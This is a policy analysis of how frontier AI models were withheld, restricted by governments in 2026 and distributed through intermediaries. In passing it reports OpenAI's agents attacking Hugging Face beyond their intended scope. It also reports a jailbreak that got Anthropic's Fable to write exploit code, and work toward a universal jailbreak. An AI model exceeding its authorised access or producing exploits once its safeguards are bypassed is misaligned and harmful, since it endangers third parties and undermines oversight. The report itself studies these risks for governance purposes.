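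The second danger could develop gradually, as a company uses its model to speed up research, builds a better model and uses that one to go faster still. If it sells none of these models, customers and rivals lose the benefits they might have gained from them, and outsiders, including governments, see only what the older models can do. The company's lead can also become more valuable without getting longer. If progress doubles in speed, a four-month lead contains as much progress as an eight-month lead did before.

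There is some evidence that laboratories' internal models are more capable than their public ones. Altman told Axios (2026) in September that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". He had an interest in building anticipation, and some gap is normal because companies test models before releasing them. In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame's account, employees said that the next models surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, but were harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training more advanced ones, but neither had announced either decision.

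The mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, and its mathematical library said they had verified it. The proof shows outsiders that an unreleased model can be extremely valuable in use, but not that it could run a company or speed up AI research by a given amount.

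In NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*, Altman describes two ways AI could go badly wrong, one of which is that a single person, company or country becomes far more powerful than the rest. His answer is competition among several companies with different approaches: "I don't think only us having it is good either." The lead changed hands rapidly in November, which suggests that no company was far ahead among the models on sale.

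Competition between laboratories protects much better against one dominant company than against a small group of them. If five companies all kept their best models, each would limit the others' power, but every other business would still have to work with weaker tools. Nobody could tell from the public rankings which laboratory had the best internal model, either.

Company governance might provide another check. Anthropic's prospectus describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that is meant to choose most of the board and protect the company's public purpose. The seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. This structure makes it harder for investors to force the company to put profit first, but it gives customers and the public no vote on how Anthropic uses its internal models.

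Keeping a dangerous model inside a laboratory reduces the risk of misuse by customers, but other risks remain. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares pre-release testing of AI with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests work because the main danger is to the person who uses the product. A powerful AI model can endanger other people before anyone buys it, so METR argues that testing before public release is not enough. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is an example of this danger. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks.

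Even if a laboratory does not sell every model, independent inspectors could reduce the secrecy by examining its internal models and reporting on their abilities, without giving attackers access. This would help governments notice a growing gap between internal models and those on sale, but it would not help a software company that has to compete against a laboratory with a better model.

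## What power do governments have over who gets a model?

Governments sometimes influence who may use a company's AI models. On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a White House request to launch GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public. Congress had passed no law designed for either step, and Commerce relied on export rules written mainly for goods and technical information. The European Union has a law for this purpose. Since 2 August 2026, its executive, the European Commission, has been able to require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model.

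### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order required federal agencies to design a voluntary procedure for "covered frontier models", those that pass a government threshold for advanced cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies but cannot work it out from public documents.

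A participating developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though some summaries describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners then have the model to themselves, so a company that followed every step could wait much longer than 30 days before selling the model to everyone.

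The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. But it does not forbid a licensing scheme based on another law. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers, one of which Commerce used ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Fable

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could then use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable: the public. Mythos: Glasswing partners |
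| 12 June | Commerce required a licence for access by foreign nationals | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted listed organisations from the Mythos licence | Fable: no customers. Mythos: about 100 US institutions |
| 26 June | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models | Fable: the public, from 1 July. Mythos: approved organisations |
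| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally | The public |

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies it as an "is informed" letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses such letters to impose a licence requirement on a single company, with immediate effect and no public rulemaking. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. According to Mondaq, it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

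The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak.

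The letter gave a broader reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign service could use a jailbreak to get what Fable's filters withheld. But Lutnick's concern doesn't explain why the restriction also covered a Canadian hospital or a French school.

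The letter of 26 June restored Mythos first, letting Anthropic supply it to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. This was practical because Mythos had a short list of known customers, whereas Fable had a vast number whose nationality Anthropic could not check. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

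Before Commerce lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further commitments, including early government access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing capacity for government tests. DW reports that Lutnick's letter linked the end of the restrictions to such promises.

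The government still had influence over which customers got Mythos after 30 June, when Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. The same announcement describes the company as still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos to its remaining Glasswing partners, at home and abroad.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, but there was no directive. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

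Altman told employees that the launch would begin with 20 partners and that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). Publicly, OpenAI called this a limited preview at the government's request. The company had planned an open launch, and in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* it objected to making this kind of process the long-term default.

During the 13-day preview, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In an interview covered by Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

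Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed the term, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary.

The known cases involved at least two government trusted-partner lists, the annex for Mythos and the group for GPT-5.6, though people often speak of a single list. The June order provides for more as new models arrive. The Mythos and GPT-5.6 lists had different legal effects. Anthropic needed a licence to serve a foreign person outside the Mythos annex, while OpenAI had agreed to limit its launch and faced no such requirement.

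### From August to December

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. In early August the administration reportedly finished it but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Several senators wrote to ask for details. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what a developer agrees to by taking part, or what happens if officials and the developer disagree about the risk.

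The framework did not end open sales of frontier models. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all put new flagship models on general sale. The government was more visibly involved with less restricted tools. At the start of December, Anthropic was still working with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access, its tier for testing critical systems.

Secrecy also makes delays hard to interpret. If a company holds a finished model for three weeks, it may be following the government's procedure, completing its own tests or waiting for more computers. Customers would need to know which in order to plan around the delay.

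### Is answering a prompt an export?

Under US law, an export can take place without anything leaving the country. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover goods and also "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

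Suppose a Canadian engineer works in Chicago on a temporary visa. If an AI company gives her a model's weights, and those weights are controlled technology, the company has probably made a deemed export to Canada. If she instead types a question into the model and reads the answer, she never receives the weights, the source code or the design. The main legal question about the June directive is whether this second case also counts as an export.

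The government had already tried to control weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the export control list. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and did not apply to published weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the rule was rescinded in May 2025, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Commerce did not rely on it in June 2026. The rule would not have settled the matter, because it covered weights, not the use of a model that stays on the developer's computers.

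There are several reasons to doubt that API access is an export. BIS said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, according to Mayer Brown. In 2016, BIS added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The bill suggests that BIS may not already have that power, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt.

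Commerce could answer that a model's outputs give away more than those of ordinary software, because rivals can use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something close to the source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a deemed export, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers one.

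Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for Commerce. Some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as an exploit that someone needs in order to use a controlled hacking tool. That could justify control over exploits, but the directive covered every use of both models, including a German teacher's request to Fable for a lesson plan. To defend such a broad ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

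The two provisions that Commerce cited also have problems. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence, but it concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for fearing such diversion, but knows of no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person.

The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology. House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that goes with it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one (S&amp;P Global, 2026). His answer leaves open whether the emerging technology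 provision required more.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate harm to Legion, so the court may never rule on whether API access is an export.

The uncertainty also affects companies that build on these models. A foreign employee at a software company, for example, may use an internal tool that sends requests to Claude without knowing which model answers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such indirect use could also count as a deemed export. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* attributes the difficulty to rules written for separate transfers between two parties, which fit poorly with a service that people can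 call from anywhere at any time.

### Does the government now license frontier models?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States in practice has a licensing system for the strongest AI models, meaning that companies need government permission before they can sell them. In its view, the administration now decides what standards these models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, without explicit authority from Congress.

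The best evidence for this view is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler said that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict any model whose developer did not follow the procedure in the June order, and that companies now knew this. He described the procedure as voluntary, but the penalty for avoiding it leaves companies little choice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues also warn, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, that companies that do not take part may find it harder to win government contracts.

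The White House's denial is formally correct. The June order required no permission, and OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 on the original date without breaking it. But the official overstated the order in telling Axios that it bars mandatory licensing, since the text only declines to authorise it. And OpenAI received its request 13 days after Commerce had taken Anthropic's models off the market.

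OpenAI's case doesn't show how voluntary the system is, because OpenAI agreed. A much better test would be a developer that refused a request and launched anyway without consequences. Until that happens, "de facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies, but it overstates how settled the system is, since a real licensing scheme would at least specify what applicants had to prove.

#### Favouritism and free speech

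Secret criteria make it easier for officials to reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that grants its own party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other party. The Center has no evidence that this has happened, but it notes that the Defense Department had been trying to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Rozenshtein adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive, and that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities.

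These facts justify suspicion, but they do not prove that the government acted out of spite. The original warning reportedly came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Commerce also lifted the controls within three weeks. If the government published its reasons, both sides would benefit, because an honest official currently has no way to show that a decision was fair.

Free speech is a separate objection. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American civil-liberties group, has long argued that the First Amendment protects speech people make with AI. Legion claims in its lawsuit that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", a category that Congress has shielded from sanctions law. The export regulations lack an identical protection but exempt published software, which is a plausible defence for Anthropic, according to Harvard Law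 Review.

The free-speech argument would be strongest if officials made a model's release depend on what it told users about politics, a possibility that also worries the Center for American Progress. It is less clear how far the argument would protect a service that writes working exploits on request. So it may rule out some conditions on a release, but not every restriction.

#### What the shutdown cost, and what it achieved

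American investors and executives complained that the shutdown gave foreign rivals time to catch up. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) expects careful customers to split their work between suppliers or hesitate before using American models in critical operations. These harms continue after the models return, because the government has shown that it can shut them down again. They also affect people abroad who had no part in the dispute.

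Sacks has mostly taken the other side of this argument. Rozenshtein relays an account in which Sacks defended the directive as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety, and claimed that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work.

Anthropic's tests suggest the danger was much smaller. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from the previous year. If that is right, the shutdown kept almost nothing from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the same department that issued the directive, and Kessler named it as the body that assesses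 such risks. The government has not published the evidence it relied on.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, found the decision "baffling" for another reason: the government was loosening controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off close allies from Anthropic's models. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue more broadly that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that governments can still regulate it at home.

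There is still a case for giving the government power to stop a release. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable in a short test. If someone had completed the jailbreak, attackers might have gained a wide range of Mythos's hacking skills from a publicly available model. Congress could not pass a law in time, and a company might refuse a request to stop the release.

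This is why many critics of the directive still want a shutdown power. Anthropic itself supports one if the process is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, objects that the government chose the fastest and least accountable tool it had.

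### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission explicit powers that the US government lacks. Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model first, and demand access through an API or to the source code to do so. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

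A company that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For scale, 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

| | US voluntary framework | US export letter of 12 June | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials can act | Before release | Before or after release | Once the model is on the EU market |
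| What they can require | Nothing, on paper | A licence for access by any foreign person | Changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Where the effect falls | Wherever the developer delays its launch | Worldwide, in practice | The EU |
| The company's chance to respond | Depends on unpublished terms | Talks, but no formal hearing first | Normally at least ten working days, except in urgent cases |

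The AI Act would have suited the Fable dispute better in one respect, because the Commission must give reasons and Anthropic would therefore have had a written case to answer. But the Act leaves much to judgment. "Restrict" could plausibly include limiting a model to vetted customers, though Article 93 has no rule for how the Commission should choose them. And withdrawing a model in Europe would not stop an attacker elsewhere from using it against a European company.

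Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers' agreement to test frontier models before release. Levi and colleagues, writing in June, considered this a more established government role than the American framework, although both were voluntary at the time.

### What Congress could change

The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether BIS can regulate API access to controlled technology, but would not by itself settle when BIS should use that power. If the bill became law without further safeguards, the next letter might closely resemble the one of 12 June but be far harder to challenge in court.

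Two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, address the wider problem. The Center for American Progress describes both as early attempts to address some of the issues and wants Congress to go further. The Center would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Any administration would have to follow those rules whichever law it used, so it could not avoid them by using export controls.

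War on the Rocks proposes a new agency to review AI security, with emergency powers and protection against capture by the companies it oversees. A specialist agency would know more about jailbreaks than a trade office does, but it would take time to build.

Maldonado sets out a more gradual procedure, modelled on how researchers report software flaws. The government would describe the jailbreak to the company in writing and in confidence, and the company would have a fixed period to repair its safeguards. If the repair failed, officials could require extra filters for the dangerous behaviour or limit the model to vetted users. They could order a complete shutdown only after these steps, or immediately if there were a credible risk of catastrophe. Under this procedure, Anthropic could have trained its new classifier while Fable stayed online.

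Officials would also need a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much they add to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. A jailbreak that worked on the first try, for many kinds of attack, and gave help that other models can't would score high on most of the four. These are sensible things to measure, though a government should not simply adopt a company's scale for judging its own products.

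The hardest part of drafting such a law is deciding how fast the process should move. Ten working days to respond is reasonable for a narrow jailbreak but much too long if attackers are using the model against a power grid. A short emergency order could cover an attack like that, provided it expired automatically unless officials published their reasons and a court agreed to extend it. Officials could leave the technique out of the published reasons and show it to the judge in private.

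Even a well-drafted shutdown power would work only on models that a company still hosts, so Maldonado would have any compulsory testing of open-weight models done before the weights are published. She would also require officials to show, before restricting an American model, that attackers cannot get the same capability from an open-weight or foreign one.

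## How would distribution through authorised intermediaries work?

A small hospital can apply for a restricted model, but it may have nobody who knows how to use one. An authorised intermediary could act on its behalf. Authorised intermediaries are cloud providers, security companies or other bodies with permission to supply a model, or services built on it, to others. They could help thousands of organisations that will never get their own approval, but the developer would know less about who benefits from its model and which computers the model is testing.

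### Three arrangements

| | Cloud marketplace | Security company | Public or sector body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the intermediary does | Passes on the developer's model and bills for it | Uses the model itself and sells the results | Vouches that a user really is a hospital, utility or school |
| What the user gets | The model | A report, a patch or a feature in a security product | Its own access, often with training |
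| Who approves the user | The developer, then the cloud provider | The security company | The developer, relying on the body's word |
| Current example | GPT-5.6 Cyber on Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI's Daybreak partners | OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC comes closest |

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to other companies' models through Bedrock. In August 2026 it added OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to AWS's *Daybreak Red*, a customer must first enrol in OpenAI's trusted-access programme and then ask AWS for access. Both companies must approve the customer, so Bedrock doesn't give access to anyone OpenAI would reject. This route mainly suits approved customers that already keep their data and billing with AWS.

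Customers who buy through an intermediary give up some choice. AWS offers GPT-5.6 Cyber only from its Ohio data-centre region. The model costs $13.75 per million input tokens and $82.50 per million output tokens there. OpenAI lists two Daybreak models on Bedrock, both from the GPT-5.6 generation, although some direct customers can already use GPT-6 Cyber.

A security company can use a restricted model to serve organisations that have no approval to use it themselves. OpenAI started its partner programme in June 2026, when ITPro reported that members could build GPT-5.5 into their products and services but keep direct access to themselves. In August, OpenAI opened its more specialised models to partners. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners including consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG, and security and network companies such as Fortinet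 and Cloudflare.

OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, the programme's current page, describes two ways partners can work. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the client receives the results. SentinelOne's experts, for example, use OpenAI's cyber models to analyse malware and signs of a break-in. In a product integration, the partner builds the model into software the client uses, as Elastic does to help sort security alerts.

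Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* reports that the security company, which joined in June, promised "constrained inputs, bounded outputs" and said customers could not use its integration as a general-purpose hacking assistant. For example, a hospital might be able to ask why an alert matters, but not how to break into another hospital's systems.

Security firms need partner status for this, because ordinary Daybreak access excludes what OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* calls "externally offered security services".

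The third arrangement is the least developed. In September, OpenAI announced a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares warnings with thousands of American public bodies, including schools, hospitals and utilities, and helps them handle incidents. The pilot gives an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders training, hands-on help and access to Daybreak. The announcement, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), does not say that MS-ISAC may approve users itself. But MS-ISAC already knows its members, so it would be well placed to confirm that an applicant claiming to be a county water utility is one.

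### Proposals for wider access

OpenAI set out the idea in April 2026, in a plan that rejected both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few organisations. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) notes that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't run these models themselves. OpenAI planned to reach them through security companies, sector organisations and programmes backed by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

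The plan would also increase an approved user's duties as the model becomes more capable or refuses fewer requests. These duties include identity checks, legal declarations, minimum security standards and abuse reporting. If the risk rises, OpenAI can require the user to log in again, cut their quota, move them to a lower tier or end their access. These controls are reasonable, but OpenAI decides when to use them.

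Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal that would take some of this discretion away from developers. Its four authors, all from the cable company Comcast, call the idea Responsible Advanced Access and compare it with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the supplier time to fix it. Before that practice became standard, some researchers published flaws immediately, some suppliers denied that the flaws existed, and researchers risked punishment for reporting them.

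The authors want a public framework that answers five questions:

1. Who is eligible?
2. What must participants do in return?
3. In what order do they get access, and how does access widen?
4. Who brings the participants together?
5. Who sets the rules, and what happens to those who break them?

They argue that no developer knows enough about every industry to choose well alone. An AI company may understand web browsers but overlook the equipment that controls a power station or a telephone network. The proposal would use existing government and industry committees rather than a new licensing regime. This makes it easier to adopt, but a developer could ignore the committees' advice. Comcast runs communications networks, so it could benefit from rules that favour critical infrastructure.

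*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) considers how outside evaluators can examine closed models safely. The report, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), was supported by Google and draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It does not cover the sale of models to hospitals or security firms, but several of the risks are the same. Like an evaluator, an intermediary might lose its login details, expose sensitive material by accident or keep access after its work has ended.

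In their work for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues distinguish six types of access, rate the risks of each, and assign every protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. A law on intermediaries could usefully do the same, so that no company could assume that another was doing the checks. It would also need to cover clients, who have no equivalent in RUSI's scheme.

### A hospital hires a security firm

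Suppose a small hospital wants to know whether an attacker could break into its appointment system. It has two IT staff and no access to a restricted model, so it hires a Daybreak partner to run a penetration test.

**Identity.** OpenAI has already checked the security firm. In its usual process for businesses, an outside company, Persona, verifies the applicant's identity, and OpenAI then decides whether the applicant is suitable. A prospective partner must also show OpenAI how it plans to use the model. The firm is largely responsible for checking the hospital. OpenAI says the safeguards for a partner's work "can include" identity verification, defined testing limits, logging and human oversight, depending on the job, but it does not publicly promise that every client will go through the same checks.

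The hospital permits the firm, in writing, to test certain systems on certain dates. The hospital's permission may not be enough, because it may not control every system it uses. For example, a software supplier may run the appointment system for dozens of hospitals on shared computers, in which case the supplier must agree too. The model can't verify these permissions from a prompt that claims the test is authorised.

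During the test, the firm's staff operate the model. Because OpenAI advises users to isolate the model from sensitive live systems, they might test a copy of the appointment system first. Even if the firm is honest and has valid permission, its agent could stray onto the wrong network, as OpenAI's own agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

**Records.** OpenAI can normally see the firm's requests and the model's answers, unless the firm has an agreement that limits data retention. The firm should keep its own record of what the agent did and who approved each risky step. The hospital does not automatically get a copy, so its contract should require one.

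**Incidents.** If the agent takes the appointment system offline, the firm or the hospital will notice before OpenAI does. The hospital needs to know immediately so it can switch to paper. OpenAI needs to know whether the model exceeded its limits, because the same fault could affect other users. OpenAI's April plan lists abuse reporting among the duties of trusted users but sets no deadline, and an agent's accidental error may not count as abuse.

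**Cutting access.** The hospital can withdraw its permission, and the firm can stop the test or remove an employee's access. OpenAI can also stop the test by suspending the firm, but that could interrupt the firm's work for every other client, including any under attack.

The table shows what each of them can see if their contracts do not require any further sharing.

| Information | OpenAI | Security firm | Hospital |
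|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the firm's approval checks | Yes | Yes | Only what the firm tells it |
| Hospital's identity | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Written permission for the test | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Requests to the model and its answers | Usually | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Final report | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the hospital fixed the flaws | No | Only if it checks | Yes |

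OpenAI therefore can no longer see the facts that separate an authorised test from a crime. If a hospital used the model itself, OpenAI could compare the hospital's requests with the organisation and purpose it had approved. When a security firm uses the model for 200 clients, OpenAI sees 200 sets of targets under the name of the one firm it approved.

Product integrations make individual clients even harder to distinguish, because one product may send all their requests through the same account. A product that only explains alerts, though, gives a dishonest client little to misuse. A managed penetration test is riskier, but trained staff can look at the target and ask questions. The developer's loss of visibility is most worrying when a partner offers clients a flexible tool and does not review how they use it.

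### How the chain fails

Approving an intermediary protects the model only while outsiders cannot use the intermediary's access. Outsiders did gain access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Just Security does not identify the vendor or describe what the intruders did, so the incident is little help in judging how much harm such leaks cause. The vendor may only have supplied services to Anthropic, so the leak is not evidence that a security firm serving clients failed. It does show that selecting customers carefully is not enough, because every contractor with a working login needs checks as well.

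Security companies are attractive targets because they often have access to many clients' computers. TechInformed warns that OpenAI's plan shifts more of the oversight risk onto intermediaries. It cites a report by Guardz, which sells protection to IT providers. In the report, abuse of the tools that providers use to manage computers remotely accounted for 26% of detections on clients' devices. This figure does not measure how often the providers themselves are hacked. But a thief who took over a security company's account could gain both a hacking model and a list of organisations to attack.

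Unofficial resellers show what can happen when nobody checks the intermediary. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without saying publicly how they obtain it. These resellers attract people who can't afford official access or live where the developer doesn't offer it. OpenAI's business terms prohibit customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys.

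The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for the same services elsewhere and found 17 shadow APIs used across 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

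Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models on each of three popular services, 24 combinations in all, and compared the results with those from the official APIs. One test used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to a chosen set of questions. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the fingerprint did not match the advertised model. In another three, the model's name matched but its answers differed substantially from the official version's.

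Some buyers may have received a much weaker model than they paid for. Two services sold what they called GPT-5, but its answers most closely resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In another case, a supposed GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B. But in four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same family. Those four don't look like attempts to save money, and could reflect poor record-keeping by the reseller or a mistake in the test.

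To test the fingerprinting method, the researchers set up six services, three honest and three that substituted another model. The method was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of decisions. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest services on average, so false positives can't explain all 11 failures. The error rate might be higher for substitutions the researchers did not test. They also caution that a match is evidence, but not proof, of which model answered, and that it does not reveal the reseller's intentions.

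The results on medical questions matter most for a hospital. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions on a medical exam correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through the three resellers. It still passed the fingerprint test on all three. Something other than an obvious substitution may have lowered the accuracy, and a buyer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop.

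Safety tests run through the resellers were also misleading. On one set of harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with about 0.67 through the resellers, so a researcher who relied on a reseller would have concluded that the model was safer than it was.

The study excluded official cloud marketplaces and companies that disclose where they send requests, so it provides no evidence that AWS or a Daybreak partner substitutes models. It does show why a client should be able to find out which model did the work, especially in a managed service, where the client never uses the model directly and so can't run even a simple comparison.

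### What a law would have to require

The US Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for cloud providers, which rent out computing power, is a useful starting point. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers, a type of know-your-customer check. Providers would have had to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and network addresses, certify their compliance each year, and ensure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks.

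Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 but had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the newer one in January 2025 but left in place the older one, which he had signed in January 2021.

The proposal's most valuable idea is that a provider remains responsible for checking its resellers. If the same principle applied here, OpenAI could not appoint a security firm as a partner and then ignore how that firm chose its clients. But the rule would not have been enough, even if Commerce had finished it. It covered computing power on which customers run software of their choice, and a request to a hosted model does not clearly fit that description. It was also aimed at foreign customers, but someone in the United States could misuse a model just as easily.

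An identity check does not establish permission. A penetration tester with a valid passport can still attack a hospital that has not authorised the test. For restricted models, the law would have to connect each identified user to an authorised target and to the record of what the model did. The table divides those duties between the parties.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developer | Publish the criteria for intermediaries, check them regularly, warn them about dangerous faults and be able to suspend one client or employee without stopping all of a partner's work |
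| Cloud marketplace | Confirm that the developer's approval is still valid, keep account records and act quickly when the developer suspends a user |
| Security company | Verify each client, obtain written permission for each target, keep records, control staff access and report serious incidents |
| Public or sector body | Verify members before vouching for them and tell the developer when a member's status changes |
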